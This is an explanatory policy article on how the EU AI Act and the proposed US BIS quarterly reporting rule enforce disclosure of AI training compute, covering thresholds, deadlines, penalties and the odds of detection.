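# Enforcing mandatory reports of AI training compute

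## What a training-compute report is and how it can fail

In a training-compute report, an AI developer tells a regulator how much computation it has used, or will use, to train a model, or at least that the amount exceeds a legal threshold. The European Union has required such notices for the largest general-purpose models since August 2025. The United States required something similar under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. Legislators who create such a duty must also decide how to treat developers that report late, report falsely or never report. Lateness is the easiest to punish because an official can see a missed deadline without knowing anything about the model. It is much less clear whether fines for lateness do any good if nobody checks the reported figure.

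### Training compute and the threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, an enormous number that specialised chips carry out. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would be the car's speed.

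*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. One Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 53,000 chips for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so the developer would need more chips or more time.

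A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP and presumes that a general-purpose model above that level matches the most advanced ones and so carries "systemic risk". The revoked American order used 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price they admit is optimistic. The European Commission estimates, in a question-and-answer document, that training at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros. At either price, the thresholds exclude hobbyists and most universities.

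Regulators mostly care about what a model can do, and compute is a rough guide to that. Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy for risk. More compute goes with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors with more capability, and more capability with more risk, but each link is loose. They still want compute as the first filter, largely because it can be known before training. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, but developers can calculate compute from the planned size of the model and the amount of training data. They do this in advance because they have to reserve the chips and find the money, so a regulator can learn about a very large run before it starts.

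Sastry, Heim and colleagues add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is hard to hide. A large training run often needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. They describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, and list compulsory reporting of training compute, by developers and by cloud companies, among the ways a government could see what is being built.

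The field has no agreed standard for which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on general data. The EU also counts later work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic training data. The difference used to be small. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and at most about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. But the difference may be growing. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

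Heim and Koessler think the exact method hardly matters, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold every year. Their argument is fair when a compute threshold is used as a filter, but less convincing when it is used to impose fines. A developer whose model comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by one method and 0.95 × 10^25 by another has either broken the law or not, and its lawyers will ask which method the law prescribed.

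### What a law can ask for

The minimum a law can require is notice that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires such notice. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the provider learning that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the condition has been or will be met.

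A regulator learns from a bare notice only that the model is over the compute threshold. If the company must also state the compute figure, the regulator can compare it with other evidence, but the figure can be wrong in a way that a bare notice can't. The EU asks for the figure in two ways. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a trade-press report, the notice must give the estimated compute and the method of calculation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, including the computational resources used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This second duty starts at an indicative 10^23 FLOP, far below the systemic-risk threshold, so the AI Office can ask for the figure from a company that has never sent a notice.

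Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from the documentation duty unless the model counts as a systemic risk, so a developer who wrongly places an open model just under 10^25 may have no documentation to hand over. The exemption partly makes up for this by requiring the developer to publish the model's parameters and architecture, which outsiders can use to estimate the training compute themselves.

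Registration is a separate duty that applies to the company rather than to a particular training run. The New York statute, as published by the State Senate, requires a large frontier developer to keep a current disclosure statement on file with a state office, listing its identity, business names and addresses. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the state now separates large developers from others by annual revenue, with a threshold of $500 million, whereas an earlier version of the law used compute. Officials can check revenue more easily than compute. But a list of names and addresses only tells them whom to ask, and a developer can keep its registration accurate and current while hiding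 a training run.

### Four ways a report can fail

To call a report late, an official needs to know when it was due. That can be hard to determine under a rule like Article 52, where the two weeks may start when the provider *knows* that the model will cross the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues describe six points at which a developer's compute estimate becomes more certain, from the planning of infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training to the end of the run. They would start the two weeks when the developer commits its chips to the main run. But their table places that moment between a few days and two weeks before training, while their summary recommends a first notice three to four weeks before. If specialists can't settle on a date, a developer could dispute one too, and a fixed filing date would avoid that.

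None of this helps if the official doesn't know that a run took place. Until something arrives, a late report and a missing report look identical from the regulator's side. To find an undeclared run, the regulator needs outside evidence that a developer had the means to carry it out, or that a model on the market must have come from one. Erben and colleagues go through several sources:

- a map of large computing clusters and their owners, built from public announcements, chip sales or, at the extreme, satellite images;
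- identity checks by cloud companies on customers who rent very large amounts of compute, modelled on the rules against money laundering;
- benchmark scores, which allow a rough guess at the compute behind a model;
- employees who come forward.

Few companies own or rent enough chips for such a run, so the list of suspects is short. But about three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, and a European regulator has no obvious power to demand their records. Article 52 lets the Commission designate an unreported model as a systemic risk if it "becomes aware" of the model, but the Commission would first have to find it.

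Under-reporting means filing a report that gives less compute than the developer used. The regulator already knows about the run but needs a second figure that doesn't depend on the developer's word, which could come from a cloud company's billing records or from electricity use. Erben and colleagues also suggest making developers calculate the figure in two ways, once from the hardware and once from the design of the model, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. But a much smaller understatement can be enough to avoid regulation. A developer with a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has to shrink the figure by only a little over a factor of three to fall below the EU threshold. It can also adjust the inputs so that both calculations agree. Erben and colleagues concede that such comparisons cannot detect outright fraud, because the official never gets access to the hardware.

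This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Sastry and colleagues (2024) that compute is easy to verify. Lennart Heim co-wrote both works, so they don't represent rival camps. The 2024 paper describes a general property of computing power. The 2025 study examines what a particular regulator could do with its existing powers, and concludes that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements. The 2025 assessment should carry more weight for enforcement.

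A report can also be incomplete. If the law lists what a report must contain, a clerk can spot a blank field, but Article 52 has no such list. Erben and colleagues propose one: the number and type of chips, the expected efficiency, the method of estimation and its assumptions, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a timeline. Even with a good form, a clerk can spot only the omissions that leave a field blank. If a developer reports its pre-training compute but leaves out the fine-tuning that the EU also counts, every field is filled in but the total is too low. This is under-reporting, and an official would need a description of the whole training process to notice it.

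### Penalties and the odds of detection

The simplest penalty is a one-off fine for each violation. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps it at $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster. A daily fine grows for as long as the report is missing or uncorrected. New York's is $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Under a repeat-offence rule, the penalty depends on the developer's record. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Legislators who write such a rule must either set a look-back period, which limits how long earlier violations count, or let them count indefinitely.

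The argument for tying fines to turnover is that a fixed sum matters little to a very large company. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the ceiling once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

Other tools don't start by fining the company. A correction order requires the developer to file or amend a report by a certain date, and is mainly useful because refusing to comply is a separate violation that is easy to prove. A criminal penalty usually requires proof of intent. A bill on lobbying and campaign-finance reports from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (2026) includes both approaches. Someone who doesn't file a required correction within ten business days of a notice may owe $25 a day, up to $1,000, and anyone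 who wilfully fails to report the correction commits a gross misdemeanour. Finally, a regulator can make a disciplinary referral to a body with power over an individual's job, public office or professional licence. A manager who isn't worried by a fine on the company may take that more seriously.

Whether any of these deters a developer depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine. If *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *G* what the developer gains by breaking the rule, then a developer who cares only about money will comply when

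*p* × *F* > *G*.

The condition leaves out reputation and does not apply to honest mistakes. It is still a good first test, because it shows when a fine that looks large is too small.

Suppose a developer saves $500,000 in safety testing, security work and delay by not declaring a run, and the regulator has a one-in-twenty chance of finding out. With a fine of $1 million, New York's cap for a first violation, the expected penalty is 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000, a tenth of the gain. To deter the developer, the regulator would need a better than even chance of detection or, at one in twenty, a fine above $10 million. When a report is late on a run the regulator already knows about, detection is almost certain, so the expected penalty is nearly the full daily fine.

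A higher cap for repeat violations adds little to the expected fine here, because it applies only if the regulator caught an earlier violation. Suppose the developer plans to hide two runs and has the same one-in-twenty chance of being caught each time. Tripling the cap raises the expected fine for the second run by $5,000, to 0.05 × (0.05 × $3,000,000 + 0.95 × $1,000,000), or $55,000. But a regulator would presumably look harder after catching the developer once.

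## The United States' quarterly reports under the Defense Production Act

If the US scheme had taken effect, companies planning very large training runs would have emailed reports to the government on the same four dates each year. Officials could then have noticed if a company already on their list failed to file. The penalties came from the Defense Production Act of 1950.

### From executive order to proposed rule

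Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information on an ongoing basis from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". Roughly, that means a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Alongside this definition, the order set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

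An executive order instructs officials, but it needs a statute to bind a private company. This one relied on the Defense Production Act. Section 705 of the Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the President demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Earlier delegations had passed that power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that surveys defence suppliers.

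BIS therefore had to present AI reporting as a defence matter. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) argued that makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software already use AI, so the government needs to know who can build the most capable models and whether those models are reliable and secure. This is a good argument for counting companies and clusters, but a weaker one for requesting the results of tests of whether a model can replicate itself. BIS wanted those results too, on the ground that the defence industry must prepare for hostile uses of AI. A company that wanted to fight a demand for information would probably have challenged the request for those results first.

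On 26 January 2024, less than three months after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It didn't need a new rule to do this, because its regulations already required anyone who received one of its surveys to answer. BIS proposed a permanent rule that September, and its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the survey a pilot.

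In the pilot, BIS chose which companies to write to. Under the proposed permanent rule, a company would have had to recognise that the duty applied to it and come forward. That is more workable for a regulator that can't name every developer, but a company could also leave a training run undeclared.

### The proposed procedure

The proposal covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. The duty to report would therefore have applied to an American company training abroad, but not to a foreign company doing the same. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

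Either of two activities would have triggered a report. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and that training includes both pre-training and fine-tuning. But it defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns from data, and gave no instruction to add successive processes together. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but the developer could argue that these were two runs, each below the threshold.

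The other trigger was acquiring or building a cluster with machines networked at more than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. BIS excluded "sparsity" from the calculation, meaning the higher speeds that chip makers quote for arithmetic that skips zeros. About 320,000 A100 chips would reach the threshold at their rated speed. Running at full speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under 12 days.

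A cluster half the size of the reporting threshold would need about 23 days at full speed, or ten weeks at a third of that speed, to train a reportable model, so a developer could train one on a cluster that nobody had to report. From a cluster report, BIS could have worked out the most compute the owner could have used in a given period, but not whether the owner had used it on one large model or fifty small ones.

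A company with something to report would have gone through these steps:

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, it emails BIS a notice of its reportable activities, including those it plans for the next six months. The April notice covers plans up to 15 October.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, BIS sends them back and the company has 14 days to resubmit. This repeats for as long as anything is missing.
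4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for more time.
5. When it no longer has anything to report, it emails BIS to affirm this on each filing date for seven quarters. After that it can stop.

Each quarterly notice would have covered the next six months, so most runs would have appeared in two notices before they began. A run planned well in advance for 1 October would have appeared in both the April and July notices, and BIS could have asked about any difference between them. If a company decided on a run just after filing, the run might have started before BIS heard of it, but the delay could not have exceeded about three months.

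The filing date is clear, but BIS left open what counts as having "plans" for a training run. A company may have a budget for a run, a reservation for chips and three competing designs, and still maintain that it has no plan. This ambiguity would have mattered most for a company's first notice, since a company already reporting could expect questions every quarter.

The affirmations in step 5 are a clever part of the design. If a known developer doesn't send its email, a clerk can see that the report is late, and a developer that wants to hide a run has to make a false statement in writing. But a developer owes no affirmations until it has sent a first notice, and it can stop sending them after seven quarters with nothing to report.

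The proposal did not require BIS to ask for a compute total. It did require questions about training activities and their security, ownership and protection of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), safety test results, and other information about safety or national security. BIS could have added a question about compute, and probably would have, because otherwise the notices it received would have contained no compute figure to check.

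BIS invited comments on every aspect of the proposal until 11 October 2024, and asked particularly about how often companies should report, how to collect and store the sensitive data, and where to set the thresholds. It did not list verification or penalties among these topics. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee, which is very little compared with the cost of the training run.

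### What a missing or false report would have cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adding one section to part 702 of its regulations, which governs its ordinary industry surveys, and relying on the penalties already there, which its *Industrial Base Surveys* page reproduces. If a company fails to give a complete and adequate answer on time, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company defies the subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance. Separately, anyone who wilfully fails to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to one year, or both.

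Section 705 sets those maximums and requires wilfulness. A company that missed a deadline through carelessness would have committed no crime, and there is no civil fine. Congress last changed the maximum fine in 1992, raising it from $1,000. The section sets the same maximum for an official who wilfully leaks a company's confidential answers.

The quarterly reporting requirement fit poorly with the old regulation. The penalty clause in part 702 applies to people who fail to answer a survey or request they have *received*. A developer that never sent its quarterly notice would have received neither, so the clause would not obviously have covered it. Section 705 fills the gap because it punishes wilful breach of any regulation made under it. Still, a company's lawyers could have exploited the mismatch, which BIS could have removed with one sentence.

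A general sentencing statute probably raises the maximum fine above $10,000. It lets courts fine an organisation up to $200,000 for a misdemeanour of this grade, or twice what the offender gained, unless the law that defines the offence expressly exempts it. Section 705 contains no such exemption.

Even so, the expected fine is small. The developer in the earlier example saves $500,000 by hiding a run and has a one-in-twenty chance of discovery. To fine it, prosecutors would also have to take the case and prove wilfulness. If they succeed in one discovered case in four, the expected fine is 0.05 × 0.25 × $10,000, or $125. It rises to $2,500 if the maximum fine is $200,000, and to $12,500, a fortieth of what the developer saved, if the maximum is twice the gain, or $1 million.

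The threat of prison gives individuals a personal reason to comply, and one nervous executive is enough to get a report filed. But a criminal case is slow and expensive, and BIS could not have brought one itself because the Attorney General controls all litigation under the Act. Federal prosecutors would probably not go to trial over a report that arrived three weeks late.

Lying to BIS is a separate and more serious offence. Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency faces up to five years in prison. BIS surveys also typically include a certification, in which a named official confirms that, to the best of their knowledge, the answers are complete and correct. A developer that filed a false affirmation would therefore have risked more than one that filed nothing. Prosecutors could have tried to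 treat deliberate silence as concealment under the same section, but a false answer certified by a named official is easier to prosecute.

The scheme itself had no penalty that grew with the length of a delay, as a daily fine does. A wilful delay of one day carried the same maximum penalty as one of a year, and a careless delay of any length carried no penalty until BIS issued a subpoena. Judges can impose contempt fines that grow by the day on people who defy court orders, but BIS would first have had to issue the subpoena, wait for a refusal and win a court order. Each missed notice would presumably have been a new offence, but the maximum penalty did not rise for repeat offences.

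Other federal reporting rules have penalties better suited to late paperwork. The U.S. Code's *Penalties for unlawful export information activities* and the notes beside it set a civil penalty for late export filings of up to $1,000 a day, capped at $10,000 per violation, and make it an offence to knowingly submit false information. At the full daily rate, an exporter reaches the cap after ten days, so the rule does little about long delays, but officials can penalise a short one without proving intent. The regulations for the Commerce Department's mandatory surveys of international investment, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, provide for civil penalties and court orders. They also make officers and employees who knowingly take part in a wilful violation liable to a fine or prison. BIS could not have added civil fines like these by regulation alone. Section 705 doesn't provide for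 any, so Congress would have had to add them.

BIS was better equipped to check the accuracy of reports than to punish late ones. Section 705 already allowed it to inspect a company's books, records and premises and to question people under oath, provided it first defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry. The EU study by Erben and colleagues raised the concern that officials might never get access to the hardware, but BIS could have asked a court to order entry. However, the proposal did not include a programme of inspections, a second method of calculating compute or an outside auditor, and its correction procedure applied only to incomplete filings.

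Secrecy would also have made outside checks harder. BIS treats all survey answers as confidential, with good reason, because a list of the largest clusters and their security measures would help a spy. But researchers, rivals and most of a company's own staff could not have compared its report with what they knew, so BIS would have had to catch false figures largely on its own.

### The federal position at the end of 2026

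President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act still allowed BIS to collect the reports, but BIS was no longer required to, so nobody in the administration had to finish the rule, and it never became law. In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, listed sections 702.1 to 702.6 but no section 702.7, which would have contained the AI reporting requirement.

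No general federal rule has replaced the quarterly reporting requirement. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models before release, with the definition of a frontier model still unsettled. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is also voluntary, so a company does not break the law by failing to disclose a training run. The Commerce Department issued a binding interim rule on 16 November, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it deals with Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through overseas data centres.

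The main candidate in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from June 2026. It includes duties to report AI incidents, undergo independent audits and carry out continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill was still changing at the start of December. Lau and colleagues cite a report that one of its sponsors was adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to make a similar disclosure, according to DiMolfetta's October article *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and submit to regular review by registered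 evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

These proposals focus on what models do and how companies build them, and a regular count of training compute is not among their main requirements. Their attention to audits improves on the 2024 rule, because an auditor already inside the company could also check a compute figure if a law required one. For now, any enforceable duty to disclose has to come from the states.

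BIS could still survey AI developers about their training compute. Its pilot survey needed no special AI rule, and part 702 remains in force. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS would survey about 500 organisations on additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. BIS could send the same kind of mandatory questionnaire to a dozen AI developers, though the same weak penalties would apply.

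The quarterly reports depend on the Defense Production Act, which Congress keeps renewing for months at a time. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not extend it until that November, to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The report's 2026 update records a further extension to 30 September 2026. The administration was still invoking the Act after that date, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported in October. The opening words of section 705 preserve the power to demand information for two years after the Act lapses. But the section is not among the few that Congress exempted from the expiry date, so a company that received a survey during a lapse could argue that it may ignore it.

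## The European Union's two-week deadline and turnover-based fines

Unlike the American scheme, the European Union's reporting duty is in force, and the European Commission can fine a company for breaching it without going through a prosecutor. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. The maximum fine is high enough to worry any company, but the deadline is awkward to enforce because it depends on events inside the company and partly on what the company knew. Under the American scheme, companies would have filed on four fixed dates a year.

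### When the two weeks begin

The European Commission's published text of Article 52 of the AI Act requires companies to give notice "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest. A company that has its figures ready on the second day but files on the fourteenth may therefore be in breach, though the Commission would seem petty if it pursued so short a delay.

The two-week period starts when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or when "it becomes known" that it will. The duty to notify covers any general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes a model has above 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with less compute also needs a notice if it matches the most advanced models, though no one could identify the exact day it did so.

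The deadline can move by weeks depending on which event starts the clock. Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over 90 days. The model passes the threshold on day 30, so if the clock starts then, the notice is due by day 44. If the clock starts when the developer commits its chips, ten days before the run, the notice is due by day 4. If the run totals only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 90 days, the model doesn't pass the threshold until day 82, and a clock that starts then runs until day 96, after training has ended. A developer that only just exceeds the threshold therefore gains the most time by claiming that it didn't know in advance that it would.

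Article 52 doesn't specify who has to know, or how certain they have to be, before the two-week deadline starts to run. An engineer may be sure of the total training compute while the finance department is still negotiating over chips and the board hasn't met. Erben and colleagues describe what a developer knows at each of their six possible starting points, and the drawback of starting the two weeks then.

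| Point | Usual timing | What the developer has | Drawback as a trigger for notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate size, maximum available compute | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough size, amount of data, preliminary plan | Compute estimate still very uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Method may still change |
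| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Late for prevention |
| End of training | Typically after 2–6 months of training | Final total | Too late for prevention |

Erben and colleagues prefer notification when a developer commits resources to a training run, because the developer then has a confident estimate but hasn't yet used most of the compute. Before that point, even after scaling experiments (smaller trial runs that help predict how the full run will go), a developer may change its plans, so earlier notices would tell the AI Office about runs that might change or never happen. Once training has started, it is too late for the Commission to prepare before the main expense.

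Their choice is sensible for a single large run, but it fits poorly with a two-week deadline. If a developer commits its chips five days before training and takes the full two weeks, the notice arrives on the ninth day of the run. Only the phrase "without delay" requires earlier notice. Runs typically last months, so the AI Office would still have time to prepare an evaluation, but it would not have the advance warning that Erben and colleagues want.

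An early notice also makes it harder for a developer to contest the classification. Article 52 lets a provider argue, with its notice, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. But when a developer commits resources to training, it has no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the planned design with existing models, which is fairly weak evidence for an exception. A developer hoping for an exception has a legitimate reason to delay its notice, as well as less legitimate ones.

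The European Commission published its interpretation of the rules in July 2025, in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide enforcement. PPC Land reports that they require notice within two weeks when a model meets the threshold or is "expected" to. That is looser than "known", because a company can expect to pass the 10^25 threshold months before it is certain. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, says a general-purpose model's obligations apply from the start of its pre-training run.

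A separate question-and-answer page, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says providers must notify "when they know they are developing" one of the most advanced models. This wording is compatible with starting the two-week period when a provider commits resources, and hard to reconcile with waiting until the training run ends. But a company could still argue that "developing" begins on the first day of pre-training. The Commission could settle this by naming an event that leaves a record, such as the signing of a chip reservation.

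Even that would not work for every model, because some developers may update a model continuously, so that compute accumulates with no obvious start or finish. Erben and colleagues would then count the deadline from when the developer commits to a training programme that it projects will exceed the threshold within a set period. They would also add the original compute to the new compute when one company builds heavily on another's model. The second company may not know the original figure, which would give it an honest reason to report late.

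The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, starts time periods under the AI Act on the working day after the event that triggers them. A document sent digitally counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. If that rule extends to Article 52 notices, a company that files on the last afternoon could miss the deadline if the Commission doesn't acknowledge the filing until the next day.

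The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that came onto the market after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a missing notice for an older model may not be late yet.

### What Article 101 punishes

The fines for providers of general-purpose models are in the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission can impose one if a provider intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

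- breaches "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure that the Commission has requested;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Article 101 doesn't specifically list late notice, so the Commission would have to fine it as a breach of a relevant provision. The article doesn't say which provisions are relevant, but the natural reading is that Article 52 is one of them, because it places the duty to notify on the provider. The maximum fine is the same whether a notice arrives a week late, never arrives or contains a false figure. In the American scheme, by contrast, a false statement was a much more serious offence than a late report.

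The EU can fine a company for negligence, which makes its rule much easier to use than the American one, which requires wilfulness. But the two-week period can start when it "becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold, so a company that carelessly never estimates its compute can say that it didn't know and wasn't late. It loses that defence two weeks after the model passes the threshold, because passing it also starts the period, whether or not anyone noticed.

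When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with proportionality and any commitments the provider has made, including under the voluntary code of practice. A longer delay should therefore lead to a larger fine, though no formula sets the increase. Article 101 does not mention earlier violations, so the maximum fine is the same for a developer's fourth late notice as for its first. The Commission might treat repeated lateness as making the latest breach more serious, but it would have to justify the increase itself.

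The European Commission also has no clear power to impose a daily fine. Article 101 mentions a "fine or periodic penalty payment" where it covers how to fix the amount, and the Commission's July 2026 regulation repeats the phrase in its articles on time limits. A periodic penalty payment is a sum that accrues until a company complies. But the first paragraph of Article 101, which grants the power to penalize, covers only fines, and the regulation sets procedure for decisions under that paragraph without creating another penalty. The phrase looks like a leftover from other EU laws that do provide for periodic payments, and a company ordered to pay daily would have a good case in court.

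The cap for an ordinary fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the cap is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. For a technology group with a turnover of €100 billion, the cap is €3 billion. Because the calculation uses the previous year, the cap lags behind a fast-growing company's turnover. If turnover rises from €20 billion one year to €60 billion the next, the cap in the second year is still €600 million.

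These sums are far larger than the American ones. In the earlier example, where the chance of discovery is one in twenty, a fine would have to exceed 10 million to deter a developer from hiding a run to save half a million. In euros, that is two thirds of the start-up's cap but only one three-hundredth of the group's. A large group might gain much more than €500,000, however. If hiding a run let it release a flagship model early and earn an extra €150 million, the expected penalty would only equal that gain, even with the full €3 billion fine (0.05 × €3 billion = €150 million).

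A modest fine would be enough for a late notice, but the EU has no simple way to impose one. Before issuing even a €50,000 fine for three weeks' delay, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company could then challenge the fine in court. An official with other cases to pursue would probably just email the company a warning.

### What silence can gain

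Once the Commission designates an unreported model, the provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack, as it would if it had notified the Commission. A company that stays silent therefore only delays these duties. If they cost €100,000 a month, the company would have to go undetected for five months to save the €500,000 in the example.

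One strength of the EU system is that the Commission can designate a model without proving the compute figure. Article 52 lets it act on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Erben and colleagues note that the annex allows for measures other than compute, including performance on standard benchmarks. A developer that falsely reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^25 therefore gets limited protection from designation if its model performs as well as the leading ones.

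The Commission can judge a model's performance only once the model exists, and usually only after its release. That is too late for the early warning an Article 52 notice was supposed to provide. A company can also delay its notice until just before release and appear to comply, unless somebody establishes when it committed its chips to training.

Failing to notify does put a provider at a procedural disadvantage, because a provider that notifies can argue from the start that its model deserves an exception. A provider whose model the Commission designates under the annex criteria must wait six months to ask for reassessment and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. Article 52 does not expressly give a right to reassessment to a provider whose model the Commission designated because it received no notice.

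Employees are the most likely source of information about a hidden run. When its enforcement powers began, the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider, including engineers and contractors. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, they can report in any EU language through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The AI Office has two other channels, but neither suits an undeclared run. Its general complaints tool excludes model providers' obligations under Articles 53 to 55, and the channel for companies that build on someone else's model covers only those articles. Both also require senders to identify themselves.

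Anonymity matters here because so few people know the details of a frontier training run that an employer could quickly narrow down who made a report. Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act also applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. They leave open whether that protection is enough for model providers' staff.

An employee may know about a training run without knowing whether the company reported it. Article 52 helps a little by requiring the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. An employee who can't find a released model on the list has a reason to ask whether it was reported. If the possibility of whistleblowing raised the chance of discovery from one in twenty to one in four, the fine needed to outweigh a €500,000 gain would fall from €10 million to €2 million.

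### From a question to a fine

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, in which European Commission staff discuss problems with a provider informally. The Commission calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough.

The European Commission's usual formal step is to request information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. It can ask for the documentation that providers must keep, which includes the compute used, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. For a late notice, it could ask for the chip reservation, the budget approval and the results of scaling experiments, and use their dates to work out when the two weeks began.

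A request also makes silence harder to defend. A developer that ignored Article 52 can argue about when it knew it had to report, but once it is asked directly about its largest training run, it risks a fine if it refuses to answer or lies. However, the Act does not require a named executive to certify the answer personally, and only the provider can be fined under Article 101. Lawyers may answer for a company, but the company remains fully responsible for what they say.

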